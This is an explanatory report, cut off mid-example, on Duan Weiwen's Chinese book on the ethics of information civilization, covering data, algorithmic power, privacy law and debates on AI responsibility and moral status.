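# Duan Weiwen's Ethical Foundations of Information Civilization (信息文明的伦理基础)

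## What is the book, and what does it mean by information civilization?

*The Ethical Foundations of Information Civilization* (信息文明的伦理基础) is a Chinese-language book by Duan Weiwen (段伟文), a philosopher of science and technology in Beijing. Shanghai People's Press published it in 2020. It is about the ethics of a society that runs on data, algorithms and intelligent machines.

According to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Weiwen Duan*, Duan took his first degree in physics at Central China Normal University, then a master's and a doctorate in the philosophy of science and technology at Renmin University of China. Around the time the book appeared, he directed the philosophy of science and technology department at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, and the academy's Research Center for Science, Technology and Society. He had been a visiting scholar at Oxford, Pittsburgh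 and the Colorado School of Mines. His early books include *Truss up Time* (2001), on technology and everyday life, and *Ethical Reflection on Cyberspace* (2002). *Acceptable Science* (2014) is about the foundations of contemporary science. From 2017 he led a project of China's National Social Science Fund on the philosophy of the "intelligence revolution".

Neither the book's text nor its table of contents was available, so this account uses a chapter by Duan instead, *Reflections on Information Ethics beyond the Knowledge-Power Structure* (超越“知识—权力”结构的信息伦理反思, 2008). It is twelve years older than the book, and it is unclear how much of it the book keeps. The chapter's examples are online games and virtual communities, and it does not discuss machine learning.

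### From information society to information civilization

The phrase "information civilization" (信息文明) does not occur in the 2008 essay, so Duan's own definition remains open here. Several other Chinese philosophers used the phrase in the years before his book, and they broadly agree on its meaning. Luo (2015), in *Informational Civilization's Challenge to Philosophy*, describes an emerging form of civilization based on information technology. Xiao (2015), in *The Characteristics of Information Civilization Based on Philosophy of Technology*, approaches it by studying how technology relates to the nature of a society. By 2020 the term also covered newer technologies. Wang (2020), in *信息文明时代的造世哲学* (World-Making Philosophy in the Age of Information Civilization), includes big data and artificial intelligence, and argues that people have moved from explaining and changing the world to constructing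 worlds.

"Information civilization" is a broader idea than the more familiar "information society". Luciano Floridi's *Ethics in the Infosphere* (2001) gives a common explanation of the older term, that people call theirs an information society because services that depend heavily on information have a pivotal role in it. That is mostly a claim about how an economy works. Cheng (2017), in *The meaning of Information Civilization and Its Contemporary Value*, holds that the change to an information civilization also reaches how people observe the world, make decisions, think, play and educate. A country could have many software firms and call centres without much change in any of these.

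Cheng also insists that information civilization is neither a consequence nor an extension of industrial civilization. She traces information civilization to interconnection, and industrial civilization to a separation of science from faith, which left science as a tool for controlling the world and made material self-interest the goal.

Duan's 2008 essay does not fit this view well. In it, he described the digital world as a continuation of modernity, and specifically of its habit of turning everything into a resource. He called the digital world a new frontier of "virtual capitalism" and saw interconnection as extending the old ambition to control things. If he still held that view in 2020, then on his account information civilization inherits the moral problems of industrial civilization, and a theory that assumes a clean break between the two would miss them.

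### Information ethics and its foundations

Information ethics is the branch of ethics that deals with making, storing, transmitting and processing information. Bynum's *Metaphysical Foundations for Information Ethics* treats it as a broad field that includes computer ethics, internet ethics and journalism ethics. According to the Chinese survey *论信息伦理的产生、转向与未来展望* (On the Emergence, Transformation and Future Prospects of Information Ethics), it grew out of computer ethics in the 1980s and changed direction twice. Scholars first looked at information problems from the standpoint of ethics, and some later looked at ethical problems from the standpoint of information. The survey identifies the core problem as an imbalance of information rights, caused by how some parties produce and control the flow of information.

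Talk of "foundations" predates Duan's book. In *Information Ethics*, a paper first given in 1998, Floridi complained that most philosophers looked down on computer ethics as a mere professional ethics, on a level with "Carpentry Ethics". Such a field can produce codes of conduct, but it has no theory of its own to justify them. Floridi set out to supply one, at greatest length in *The Ethics of Information* (2013). He starts from the idea that anything that exists can be described as an informational object, a bundle of properties and behaviours, and argues that every such object has at least some minimal moral worth simply because it is one. Ethics has traditionally focused on who acts and whether they act well, whereas Floridi begins with whatever is acted upon.

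Duan argues for foundations on different grounds. He argues that the makers of information space have already built interests and inequalities into it, and that these produce the harms people then complain of. The space is therefore never a neutral container to which one can add rules afterwards. On Duan's analysis, a rule limiting how many hours a teenager may play an online game might be sensible, but it would not address the business that profits from compulsive play or the designers who aim for it. He therefore looks for an "ethical architecture" (伦理架构) for the whole space. In most of the essay, he tries to justify that conclusion in four steps.

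### The dimensions of information space

Duan uses "information space" for the space-like environments that information and communication technologies create, such as cyberspace. He starts with two philosophical ideas of space. In the mechanistic tradition, which he connects with Descartes and Kant, space is a geometrical container where a detached observer can lay things out to understand and control them. For Heidegger, people are always already involved in a world, and space opens up around what they care about and do. Duan thinks information space has features of both, and he sorts these features into three dimensions.

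One is objectification (对象性). People extract information from everything that can be known, turn it into symbols, then into digits, then into a form machines can calculate with, and use the result to control things in real time. Much of this was later called datafication. Knowledge is also objectified. It is separated from the people who created it and becomes a flow of goods to produce, exchange and use. Duan draws here on Heidegger's claim that modern technology reveals the world, including people, as a "standing-reserve", a stock available for use.

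Another dimension is intentionality (意向性), the philosophical term for the mind's directedness towards something. In physical space, measurement determines how near a thing is, but in information space attention does, so something people ignore is far away even if they could reach it with one click. People search for whatever suits their interests and needs, and they send out information for others to find.

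The last is interactivity (交互性). People share this space, so some meanings must hold for several of them at once. But Duan adds that they never share it on purely equal terms. A "worldmaking power" shapes what people can attend to and how they meet, in ways that look legitimate. This leads to the second part of his argument, because it makes attention the thing worth controlling.

### How knowledge becomes power there

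In a "knowledge-power structure" (知识—权力结构), knowing more about a system or about other people gives someone power over them, and that power brings more knowledge. Duan takes this link between knowledge and power from Auguste Comte, who said that knowledge serves foresight and foresight serves power, and from Michel Foucault, who compared modern discipline to the panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. In Duan's view, everyone in information space both exercises this kind of control and is subject to it.

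He begins with the builders. Users, access companies, content providers, public information services, hardware and software makers, regulators, government departments and the state all take part in making information space, and those with more knowledge and power dominate the rest. Two feedback loops then keep them on top:

- In the technology spiral, new information technology creates a demand for still more of it. Development accelerates, and the firms that supply it become more entrenched.
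- In the market spiral, each new member makes a network more valuable to the others and raises the cost of staying out.

Duan cites Metcalfe's law to explain the market spiral. If each of a network's *n* users values it in proportion to the *n* − 1 others, its total value is proportional to *n*(*n* − 1), or roughly *n*² when *n* is large. Going from 10 users to 20 raises the total from 90 units to 380, a little over four times as much. The exact formula matters less than Duan's use of it might suggest, since any network that becomes more useful as it grows will be hard to leave.

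Duan raises the objection that if the value comes from users, they must hold the power. He answers that the market spiral runs on top of the technology spiral. Ordinary users supply the value, but they do not control the technology and can hardly reach a leading position. This reply is plausible for individuals but weaker for users who can organise and leave together, a case he does not work through.

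The structure affects people through their attention. Duan argues that the information industries work on desire because it is the strongest form of intentionality. They reduce feeling to desire, then manufacture more desire to replace the lost feeling. A small group turns the attention of the many into wealth. People absorbed in this world also spend less time asking whether the powers over them are legitimate or just. Duan adds Jean Baudrillard's notion of hyperreality, in which a simulation seems more real than the thing it simulates and people begin to measure ordinary life against it.

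Duan rejects the prediction of John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that cyberspace would become independent of the existing world. But he thinks cyberspace gives ordinary people some new power, and he points to the disclosure of information, public comment, consumer campaigns and criticism of academic work. He borrows the World Bank's list of what such empowerment needs: access to information, inclusion and participation, accountability, and the capacity to organise locally.

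### What it does to people

The third part of the essay concerns alienation, which Duan explains as the separation of something from what it ought to be. He connects it with Heidegger's idea of "falling", in which people frightened by having to choose their own lives escape into doing what everyone does, and into idle talk, curiosity and vagueness. He argues that information space makes this escape easy and that others make money from it.

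Duan describes four forms of the damage. The digital divide leaves some people behind, and it also produces and reproduces social classes. He pairs it with "information barriers", the filtering and surveillance that a pyramid-shaped distribution of power imposes on a medium that might otherwise flatten that distribution. He discusses these barriers without naming any country, and grants that they can help security. But he doubts the filtering because it may also block neutral information and new ways of creating knowledge, it usually spares corrosive entertainment because of the interests involved, and consumers end up paying for it.

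The other three forms are more personal. People who build an identity on a screen imagine how others see them, and may end up with a fragmented self. Players immersed in a virtual world lose the usual signs of passing time and start to judge it by feel. Some people become addicted. Duan compares online games to psychoactive drugs because a game's design acts directly on attention and desire, much as a drug acts on brain chemistry. The comparison puts responsibility on designers, which is a useful correction to blaming teenagers for weak will. But he supports it with Heidegger and Baudrillard and cites no measurements of how common addiction is or how it develops, so it remains a hypothesis about the mechanism.

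### What Duan proposes instead

Duan's ethics moves from the public level down to the individual. At the public level, he begins with information rights, which include access, publication, privacy, intellectual property, security and the preservation of cultural diversity. He treats these as at least negative rights, which others must not interfere with. He also holds people responsible for what they do virtually and says they must weigh near and distant effects, both online and off.

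Duan adds "justice for information ecology" (信息生态公正), modelled on environmental justice, to rights and responsibilities. He argues that people can no longer do without information space, so they need to have and use information to survive. He concludes that information rights should count as natural or human rights, and that some, such as access, might become positive rights that somebody has a duty to fulfil. But he first describes information rights as the outcome of compromise among the parties, and a few lines later he grounds them in human need. These accounts are in some tension, because a right based on need should hold even when the strong refuse to compromise, and Duan doesn't say which account takes priority.

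Duan recommends that online communities govern themselves through a repeating cycle. Members start from a rough consensus and write their first rules. When a new conflict shows where the rules fall short, they discuss it and agree on new ones. He says this will work only if a community has real procedures for ethical discussion and guidance.

Duan considers an ethics of the self the most basic layer, because each person ultimately faces the screen alone. He draws on Foucault's "technologies of the self", practices by which people examine and reshape how they live. Two principles limit the pursuit of happiness online. People must not obstruct others' legitimate pursuit of happiness, and they must not let today's pleasure weaken their own capacity to develop and be happy later. The second principle gives Duan a reason to object to addiction even when the addict harms nobody else.

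Duan calls his programme "life politics", the sociologist Anthony Giddens's term for politics about how to live, as distinct from the large-scale politics of emancipation. Grassroots power is supposed to check hierarchical power, and self-reflection is supposed to protect individuals from manipulation. This part of the essay is the easiest to doubt, because Duan's diagnosis concerns companies, states and feedback loops, but much of his remedy concerns users' habits, and he doesn't explain how better habits would slow either spiral.

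The essay's notes cite Heidegger, Henri Lefebvre, Pierre Bourdieu, Baudrillard and Giddens, among others, but never Floridi. So although Duan glosses "information space" in English as "info-sphere", nearly the word Floridi uses, the similarity is not evidence that Duan drew on Floridi's work. Other Chinese scholars, Zhang and Zhang (2018), openly used Floridi's information ethics as a resource for the ethics of artificial intelligence in *第四次革命* (The Fourth Revolution).

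Floridi and Duan both borrow from environmental thought. Floridi wants an ethics that treats the world of data and knowledge as a new environment. In the text that the journal Blesok reprinted, he bases this ethics on respect for information and its conservation. Duan wants people to have a fair share of an environment they cannot leave. If a company deleted an old archive that nobody reads, Floridi would consider the loss morally important in itself, while Duan would ask who had lost access to the archive and who had the power to decide.

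## What does the book say data and algorithms do to people?

Duan's main idea about data and algorithms is the "analytical society" (解析社会), in which organisations continuously record what people do, analyse the records and act on the results. He developed it in papers from around the time of the book, including *人工智能与解析社会的来临* (Artificial Intelligence and the Coming of the Analytical Society, 2019) and *面向智能解析社会的伦理校准* (2020). He reused the second title for an article in English, *Ethical Calibration for an Intelligent Analysis Society* (Duan, 2022). The views below come from his papers, and the book's version may differ.

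Duan's objections concern a process in which someone records a person's behaviour, combines the records into a profile, uses the profile to predict what the person will do, and treats the person accordingly. Each step can go wrong in a different way.

### The analytical society

Duan writes that an "analysis society" (his own English term) is based on using data and intelligent algorithms to analyse human behaviour. He thinks it arrived quietly, before anyone had thoroughly examined the "dataism" behind it. Wang Shijun, writing in the Chinese journal 智能社会研究 (2024), explains dataism as the belief that the world consists of data, and that the greatest good is to have as much data as possible and make it as transparent as possible. Dataism encourages datafication (数据化), the process of turning people's traits and behaviour into records that machines can process.

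Governments have counted people for centuries, and Wang Shijun uses the German sociologist Christoph Kucklick's idea of a "granular society" (微粒社会) to explain what has changed. Older surveys described people by the averages for their sex, class or level of education, whereas newer systems can describe each person separately. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, for example, held between 10,000 and 20,000 pieces of data on each of 166 million voters, and its analysts looked for what set each voter apart.

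Wang Shijun takes two comparisons from the 2019 paper. The first compares data to the lenses that appeared in the 13th century, because data let people see and measure behaviour that nobody could measure before. The second compares data to a mirror of society, but one that both reveals and constructs the reality it represents. For example, a credit score describes how someone has handled money, but once lenders rely on it, it also helps determine whether that person can buy a house.

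So for Duan, data serve a purpose from the start. He had already argued in the 2008 essay that people turn the world into information to control it. *Hermeneutical Injustice in Contemporary Social Science Research* (Bai and Guo, 2025) gives more concrete reasons to doubt that data are neutral. It argues that large datasets carry assumptions and labels and leave people out. According to the figures it cites, 37% of the world's population had never used the internet, and about 400 million people in China were not online. Gross domestic product usually omits unpaid housework and care, so development policies that rely on it overlook much of what women do.

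Some records are still less suspect than others. A bank's note that a payment arrived on 3 March is about as neutral as a record can be. The bank's purposes matter more when it decides which facts to collect and what to infer from them.

### From a record to a decision

At the recording stage, the main wrong is the loss of privacy. In the 2020 paper, which Wang Shijun quotes, Duan lists face recognition, smart wristbands, dashboard cameras and the "electronic eyes" that fill the sky. He says people set out to know the world, and the "strange fruit" of their knowledge is a world that watches them tirelessly.

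Face recognition shows why this kind of surveillance is hard to refuse. Yang (2022), in *认真对待个人信息保护的社会结构* (Taking Seriously the Social Structure of Personal Information Protection), notes that a cheap camera can capture a face from a distance, without the person's cooperation or knowledge. People who do agree to a scan usually agree only once, for convenience, and give away data about a face they can't change afterwards.

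In 2008 Duan listed privacy among the information rights that others must not violate, and in the 2022 article he calls for boundaries on the possible abuse of surveillance technology. Unlike a right of consent, such boundaries can forbid a kind of surveillance even where most people would click "agree".

A profile then adds things the person never disclosed, so even careful people don't control what others infer from what they publish. Wang Shijun repeats Kucklick's report that Facebook could infer a user's sexual orientation from public "likes" with 88% accuracy, and whether the user had bought drugs with 75% accuracy.

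Profiles may also sort people unfairly. Yang discusses COMPAS, a program that Broward County in Florida used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The journalists Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and their colleagues found that the program had rated 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. It had rated 47.7% of white defendants who did reoffend as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants who did. Yang attributes these differences to records that already reflected unequal policing.

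Duan's idea that data construct reality fits this case well, but his remedies fit it less well. The closest is the "justice for information ecology" of the 2008 essay, which concerns a fair share of information, and a defendant with excellent access to information can still get an unfair score.

Duan calls intelligent surveillance "speculative cognition", meaning that the watcher guesses what a person is like from traces of behaviour and may misread them. He describes this as a phenomenological point, one about how things appear to someone from a particular standpoint. For example, the watcher may see that a woman searched for the symptoms of depression at two in the morning, but not that she did it because she was worried about her brother.

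More data may help with such a mistake, and so may asking someone who knows the context. Bai and Guo describe research in Chicago in which former gang members helped to interpret the tweets of young people in gangs. With their help, the researchers were less likely to take a remark out of context and predict something false from it. Such help would be slow and expensive to get for a company that scores millions of people.

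A misreading does more harm when nobody can see how it happened. Yang recounts that at the end of 2020, Stanford's medical centre used an algorithm to allocate its first 5,000 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the plan gave only seven to front-line medical staff. They protested, and the hospital apologised and promised to change the plan. The staff could protest because the result was public and absurd, but someone who gets a slightly worse insurance offer has no such sign that something went wrong.

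When an organisation acts on a prediction, it exercises what Duan and others call algorithmic power (算法权力), the ability to steer people or decide about them through automated scoring, ranking and prediction. Duan writes that surveillance may improperly interfere with the agency of the people under observation, meaning their capacity to act for reasons of their own. He is particularly worried about "social computing", which calculates how people behave in order to influence them. According to Wang Shijun, Kucklick compares this to a modern casino, where nobody forces the gamblers to stay, but the operators watch them constantly and adjust everything around them to keep them there.

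Yang similarly argues that a government that uses AI to catch every minor breach of the law leaves people less room to govern themselves, even if it never punishes an innocent person. Most people follow most laws without anyone enforcing them, because they can understand a rule and hold themselves to it.

Duan responds to the problem of interference in two ways. First, he questions the aim of social computing. The abstract's English is awkward here, but he seems to be asking whether human behaviour is a "problem to be solved" at all. Second, he proposes an "ethical reflection arc" that would restrict and correct abuses of machine cognition and engineering thinking. The phrase recalls the reflex arc, the nerve pathway between a stimulus and a response, and suggests a permanent mechanism for detecting harm and responding to it. In his summary, Duan doesn't say who would operate the arc or what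 powers it would have, so it is closer to a requirement than a design.

He also needs a test for when influence is improper. A phone that reminds its owner to take a pill influences behaviour by calculating it, and few people would object. The 2008 essay's principle against trading future capacities for present pleasure may supply such a test. By analogy, steering would be wrong when it leaves people less able to choose for themselves. Under this test the casino would be wrong and the pill reminder acceptable, but many cases of advertising would remain unclear.

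### A loan example

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan and 50 of them would default (this example is not Duan's). The bank refuses everyone flagged by its score, which includes 40 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 who would repay.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refused | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Approved | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The score correctly flags 80% of the defaulters and wrongly flags only 10% of the reliable applicants. But there are so many more reliable applicants that they make up 95 of the 135 refusals, or about 70%. The bank is therefore wrong about most of the people it treats as bad risks, which is an example of the misreading Duan describes.

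The score classifies 895 of the 1,000 applicants correctly, while approving everyone would be correct for 950. The bank may still want the score because a default can cost it more than refusing a reliable applicant. If it earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 10 on a default, refusing the 135 applicants avoids 400 units of losses and gives up 95 units of profit. The bank gains from using the score whenever a default costs it more than about 2.4 times the profit on a repaid loan. This calculation counts the 95 reliable applicants only as lost profit and leaves out how refusal affects them.

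An overall error rate can also hide unfair classification. Suppose 190 of the 950 reliable applicants belong to a minority, and the score wrongly flags 38 of them, along with 57 of the other 760. The rate of wrongful refusal is then 20% for the minority and 7.5% for everyone else, but still 10% overall. Finding the difference requires measuring each group separately.

Now suppose the score flags exactly the 50 people who would default. The objection that it misreads people no longer applies, at least to repayment. The privacy objection remains and may get stronger, because the bank might need years of messages and location records to reach that accuracy. The objection to opaque judgement also remains, because an applicant who doesn't know why the bank refused her can't do anything about the reason.

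The perfect score also doesn't settle how the bank should treat the 50. It could refuse them, lend them less, or offer a repayment schedule that fits an irregular income. Seeing them only as losses to avoid is a choice, and Duan's question about treating behaviour as a problem to be solved applies to it. Zhang and Li's *Paradoxes and Paradigm Shifts in the Logical Presuppositions of Algorithmic Governance* lists such trade-offs between values among the paradoxes of government by algorithm.

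Another paradox is the self-fulfilling prophecy. An applicant who is refused a loan may turn to a more expensive lender and default because of the higher payments, and the default then seems to confirm the score. Even if the score were perfect, the bank would struggle to find out, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Unfair classification is harder to categorize. A bank using a perfectly accurate credit score would refuse nobody by mistake in any group, but it could still refuse many more people from a district that past injustice had left poor. Measuring error rates can't settle whether the bank is responsible for that disparity, which is a question about justice.

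### Are these technical defects?

Xu (2026), in *Before Ethical Thoughts*, argues that ethicists often blame algorithms for things that no ethical rule could change. He doesn't discuss Duan, but his objection applies to anyone who criticises algorithms as biased or opaque. He thinks such critics start from a social harm and demand better technology without first asking how the technology works. He argues that machine learning has three "innate technical defects", which he calls "pre-ethical".

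- Data dependence. Programmers fix the rules of a traditional algorithm in advance, but a machine-learning system gets its model from data. It needs enough data, of good quality, from conditions like those in which people will use it. A driving system that has trained only on motorways will do badly in a city.
- Bias. A model has to give some features more weight than others, and can't predict anything without assumptions.
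- The black box. Even if a company publishes its source code, nobody may be able to explain why a large neural network gave a particular answer.

Xu concludes that people should stop trying to turn algorithms into an ideal technology and deal with the consequences instead. He favours "envelopment", an idea from the Dutch scholar Scott Robbins, in which designers restrict where a system operates, what goes into it and what may come out, so that its flaws can't do much harm.

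Xu is partly right. No reform of the bank's score could remove every error, because an applicant's records don't determine whether she will lose her job next year. Yang agrees that full transparency is almost impossible for an algorithm, as it is for a human brain. Xu would have a good answer if Duan were asking for a score that is never wrong and that everyone can understand.

But Xu moves too quickly from bias as a technical necessity to bias as unfair treatment. Every model needs assumptions, but that doesn't explain why one model wrongly refuses 20% of a minority and 7.5% of everyone else. He also counts trade secrecy among the ethically neutral causes of the black box, although companies choose to keep their models secret. Some errors in the loan example are unavoidable, but the bank chooses the cut-off, and therefore how many reliable applicants it refuses for each defaulter it catches.

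Yang rejects the technical diagnosis more directly. He holds that unfairness in AI comes largely from the society that uses it, so even a very refined algorithm will carry that society's injustices. On this view, better engineering is necessary but would not have been enough in Broward County.

Duan could accept all three defects and argue that they support his case. If misreading is part of prediction, nobody can promise to engineer it away, and there is more reason to limit which decisions may rest on predictions. Xu leaves room for this reply because he grants that the social problems that arise from applying algorithms are ethical. Xu's idea of envelopment also looks a lot like Duan's boundaries.

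Duan and Xu would probably disagree about surveillance that works well. If a system predicts people accurately, uses good data and produces explainable results, Xu's list of defects gives no reason to restrict it. Duan would still object if its owners used it to steer people. His position depends less on error rates than on his claim about agency, which is the part he has argued least fully.

### What Chinese law has since required

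Since the book appeared, China has adopted rules that address some of these concerns, though this doesn't show that legislators drew on Duan. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, sets a limit at the start of the chain by requiring organisations to have a clear and reasonable purpose for handling personal information and to collect no more than that purpose needs.

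Article 24 of the law requires organisations to make automated decisions transparently and fairly, and bans them from using these decisions to impose unreasonable differences in price. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and may refuse to let the system decide alone. In the loan example, the 95 reliable applicants could ask for reasons and for a decision that involves a human. A careful loan officer might then find some of the mistakes.

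The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to services such as news feeds, shopping sites and video apps. Services must give users an option that doesn't rely on their personal characteristics, or an easy way to turn recommendations off. Users can also choose or delete the tags that a service uses to describe them. Providers may not set up algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. This last rule concerns design, as did Duan's 2008 essay, which traced compulsive play to temptation and manipulation built into online games.

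Most of these protections depend on individuals noticing a problem and acting on it. Yu (2023), in *数字时代隐私权的社会理论重构* (Reconstructing the Right to Privacy in the Digital Age through Social Theory), argues that privacy law built around the individual no longer fits digital society. He wants to combine it with society-wide protection, including regulating organisations and managing risk. Yang similarly worries about unequal power. A user gives up a lot of information for a little convenience, while the company or government department gains far more from the exchange, and a right to refuse doesn't remove that imbalance.

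The state is the harder case. The Personal Information Protection Law covers government bodies, but it exempts them from notifying people when doing so would impede their statutory duties. Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* (Rule-of-Law Risks of Digitally Empowered Government Regulation), finds that officials' collection and sharing of data still threaten people's rights, and that automated procedures can omit hearings to which people have a right. He proposes limits on what algorithms may decide, a right to refuse automated decisions, and audits and human checks for accuracy. These proposals are more specific than Duan's reflection arc and could serve as parts of one.

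The legal debate is still open. Peng (2026), in *On the Legal Governance of Digital Ethics*, wants the law to require anyone who develops or applies an algorithm to disclose it and explain how it may affect people's interests. According to *中國人工智能立法* (China's AI Legislation), a June 2026 commentary in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, China has committed to more research on AI legislation and will go ahead with drafting.

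## How does the book treat artificial intelligence as a moral matter?

Duan ties artificial intelligence (AI) closely to the analytical society. His 2019 paper pairs the two in its title, and he sees intelligent algorithms as serving the ambition to control the world that he had already criticised in his 2008 essay. This makes AI look like a stage of information civilization, but the national research project he led from 2017 concerned an "intelligence revolution", which suggests that he also saw AI as a break from what came before. The two views are compatible if the aim is still control but machines make more of the judgments.

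Duan's views on machines as moral agents are harder to establish. He wrote about the subject both before and after the book, in *机器人伦理的进路及其内涵* (Approaches to Robot Ethics and Their Meaning, 2015) and *人机伴生* (Humans and Machines as Companions, 2021). This report leaves open what the book concludes about quasi-subjects, responsibility and ethical embedding. The positions below belong to other philosophers, except where Duan's known principles bear on them.

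### Loss of control and long-term risk

Duan took long-term AI risk seriously enough to work on it. He wrote an essay called *控制的危机与人工智能的未来情境* (The Crisis of Control and Future Scenarios of AI) and later served as an expert adviser to a Fudan University report on the risks of superintelligence. This work doesn't establish how much weight he gave long-term risk in the book. The arguments set out so far concern existing harms, such as surveillance and misjudgement. In those arguments, people lose control to the machines' owners, which is a different problem from machines escaping everyone's control.

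Chinese writers of the period often separated questions about existing AI from questions about future AI. In *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (On the Current State of AI Ethics Research in China), Hou (2022) surveys work from July 2017 to January 2021 and finds one debate about whether existing AI is a subject, and another about whether future AI might become one and what dangers this would bring.

Wang Yanyu (2020) worries more about the future in *人工智能风险研究* (Research on AI Risk) than Duan does in his papers on data. He sees strong AI, meaning AI with broad, humanlike abilities, as the major future risk, and doubts that existing governance can contain it. He argues that ethical constraints fail, companies don't regulate themselves, terrorists may use the technology, and innovators treat no area as off limits.

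Most of these failures also worsen present harms. A company that ignores its own ethics code when it scores borrowers will probably ignore it when it builds something more powerful. The remedies overlap less than the failures do. A right to an explanation helps a borrower, but it wouldn't do much against a system that people can no longer correct.

Treating autonomous machines as a future prospect was reasonable around 2020, but it is much less so now. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now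 reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A theory of responsibility can therefore no longer assume that a person reviews each step a machine takes. These results don't show that the models have purposes of their own, however, and a 50% success rate would be far too low for dispensing medicine.

### Machines as quasi-subjects

A quasi-subject (拟主体) is an artificial system that acts somewhat like a moral subject without fully being one. Some Chinese authors use the idea to describe how people see machines. By 2018 it was a familiar point in Chinese legal debate that people unconsciously take intelligent machines for beings like themselves. Luo and Li (2026), in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Based on Moral Regulation Mechanisms*, give the example of Paro, a companion robot whose responses lead users to depend on it emotionally.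 Other authors use the idea to describe the machines themselves. For example, Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word for future machines that form their own goals and values.

These uses are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. For example, we can learn a good deal about a patient from their attachment to Paro, but very little about Paro itself.

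Luo and Li describe three levels of AI. Today's narrow AI is a tool that carries out moral choices its designers have written into it, more general AI would share in people's moral decisions, and superintelligence would be something close to a subject. Oddly, they illustrate superintelligence with Hangzhou's City Brain, which adjusts traffic lights to the flow of cars. They argue that it goes beyond following rules because it keeps reworking its own method, though they grant that such systems remain far from true moral subjects. The example shows adaptation but hardly any morality, because City Brain finds better ways to reach a goal that officials chose, and nothing suggests that it cares about the people on the road.

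So machines share some outward abilities with moral agents. They take in a situation, select an action and change what happens to people. Philosophers disagree about what is missing:

- *人工智能体能否成为道德主体* (Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject, 2026) answers from Marx. People become moral subjects by transforming the world through material production, and in doing so they learn to set purposes, choose values and bear responsibility. AI has no place in those social relations.
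- Ho (2020), in *反思機器人的道德擬人主義* (Rethinking Moral Anthropomorphism about Robots), points to personhood. Ho draws on the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, who studied attitudes such as resentment and gratitude that people take towards one another. A robot can't take part in relationships of that kind.
- Xia emphasises vulnerability. A living thing has to keep itself alive, so some things are good or bad for it, and he thinks all value begins there.

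If Xia is right, engineers could supply what AI lacks by building a fragile machine that must maintain itself, but on the Marxist account a fragile body would not be enough.

The Marxist paper also warns that people who treat machines as moral subjects will hand over their moral judgement to them and gradually lose the capacity for it. Duan would probably agree, since his 2008 essay described people who escape the burden of choosing their own lives. A machine that can make moral choices for them makes that escape easier.

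### Responsibility for what machines do

Luo and Li use Tesla's Autopilot to show how the usual approach of holding the designer or the user responsible can fail. After a crash, the company can say that the system is only partially automated and that the driver had to supervise it. The driver can say that the name "Autopilot" suggested otherwise, and people do become less alert after using such a system for a long time. Because both have a reasonable excuse, nobody is left to blame.

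Luo and Li therefore spread responsibility across designers, users, technical systems and their social surroundings, over the whole life of a product. This helps prevent harm because it gives more people a reason to look for problems early, but it is less useful to someone who has been hurt and wants to know who will pay.

A proposal in the 2018 legal debate would recognise some machines as "electronic persons". Suppose a patient's care robot detects that supplies are running low and orders good but expensive replacements. If the robot is merely an object, the patient must pay. If it is an electronic person acting as her agent, the law of agency can determine whether the order binds her. Under the proposal, the people behind the robot would be only indirectly liable for harm it causes, and their liability would be limited to encourage innovation. This limit is the proposal's weak point, because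 the victim bears any damage above it.

Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance*, also address the "responsibility gap", in which nobody seems responsible for a harm, in robots and other AI with bodies. They refuse to close the gap by granting moral personhood to machines that act. The Marxist paper also rejects this solution, for the political reason that blaming a thing conceals who really holds power.

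Duan's 2008 claim that the most powerful builders of information space dominate the rest supports this side of the argument. If responsibility follows power, a manufacturer that can change every robot overnight is more responsible than a nurse who can only switch one off. Duan didn't apply this principle to robots, but it would provide a way to decide who in Luo and Li's network is most responsible, which the network currently lacks.

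### Rights, responsible innovation and ethical embedding

Of the three remedies relevant here, Duan's texts most clearly support rights such as privacy, which protect people from a machine whether or not it is a quasi-subject.

Responsible innovation means that developers anticipate a technology's effects and involve the people it will affect while the design can still change. Duan's "ethical reflection arc", which would keep correcting engineering thinking, fits this approach. So does his earlier view that rules added afterwards can't repair a space whose makers have built their interests into it.

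Ethical embedding (伦理嵌入) goes further and builds moral rules or values into the machine's design. For Luo and Li, this includes turning important values into specific technical features, after designers have assessed a product's likely effects and consulted stakeholders. Wang Liang (2023), in *情境适应性人工智能道德决策何以可能* (How Can AI Make Moral Decisions That Adapt to the Situation?), distinguishes two approaches. In the top-down approach, designers choose a moral theory and program the machine to follow it. In the bottom-up approach, which Wang Liang prefers, they let the machine learn moral behaviour from examples and experience.

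### A patient refuses her medicine

Suppose a care robot brings an elderly woman her blood-pressure tablet at eight in the morning, and she says no. (This case is an illustration and doesn't come from Duan.)

The robot's designers gave it two rules, to give each dose on time and to respect a refusal, and these now conflict. If respecting a refusal always takes priority, the robot will leave the patient untreated even when she is confused and wrongly believes she has already taken the tablet. But if giving the dose always takes priority, it will pressure a clear-headed woman who refuses because the tablets make her dizzy. The designers could add an exception for patients who are unable to decide for themselves. That would be better, but the robot would then have to judge whether she is able to decide, and the rule doesn't specify how. Wang Liang thinks this problem is general, because designers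 can never anticipate every situation a machine will face.

Designers could instead program the robot to calculate consequences. Wang Liang describes one formula from early machine ethics, which adds up the pleasure and pain that an action would cause:

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

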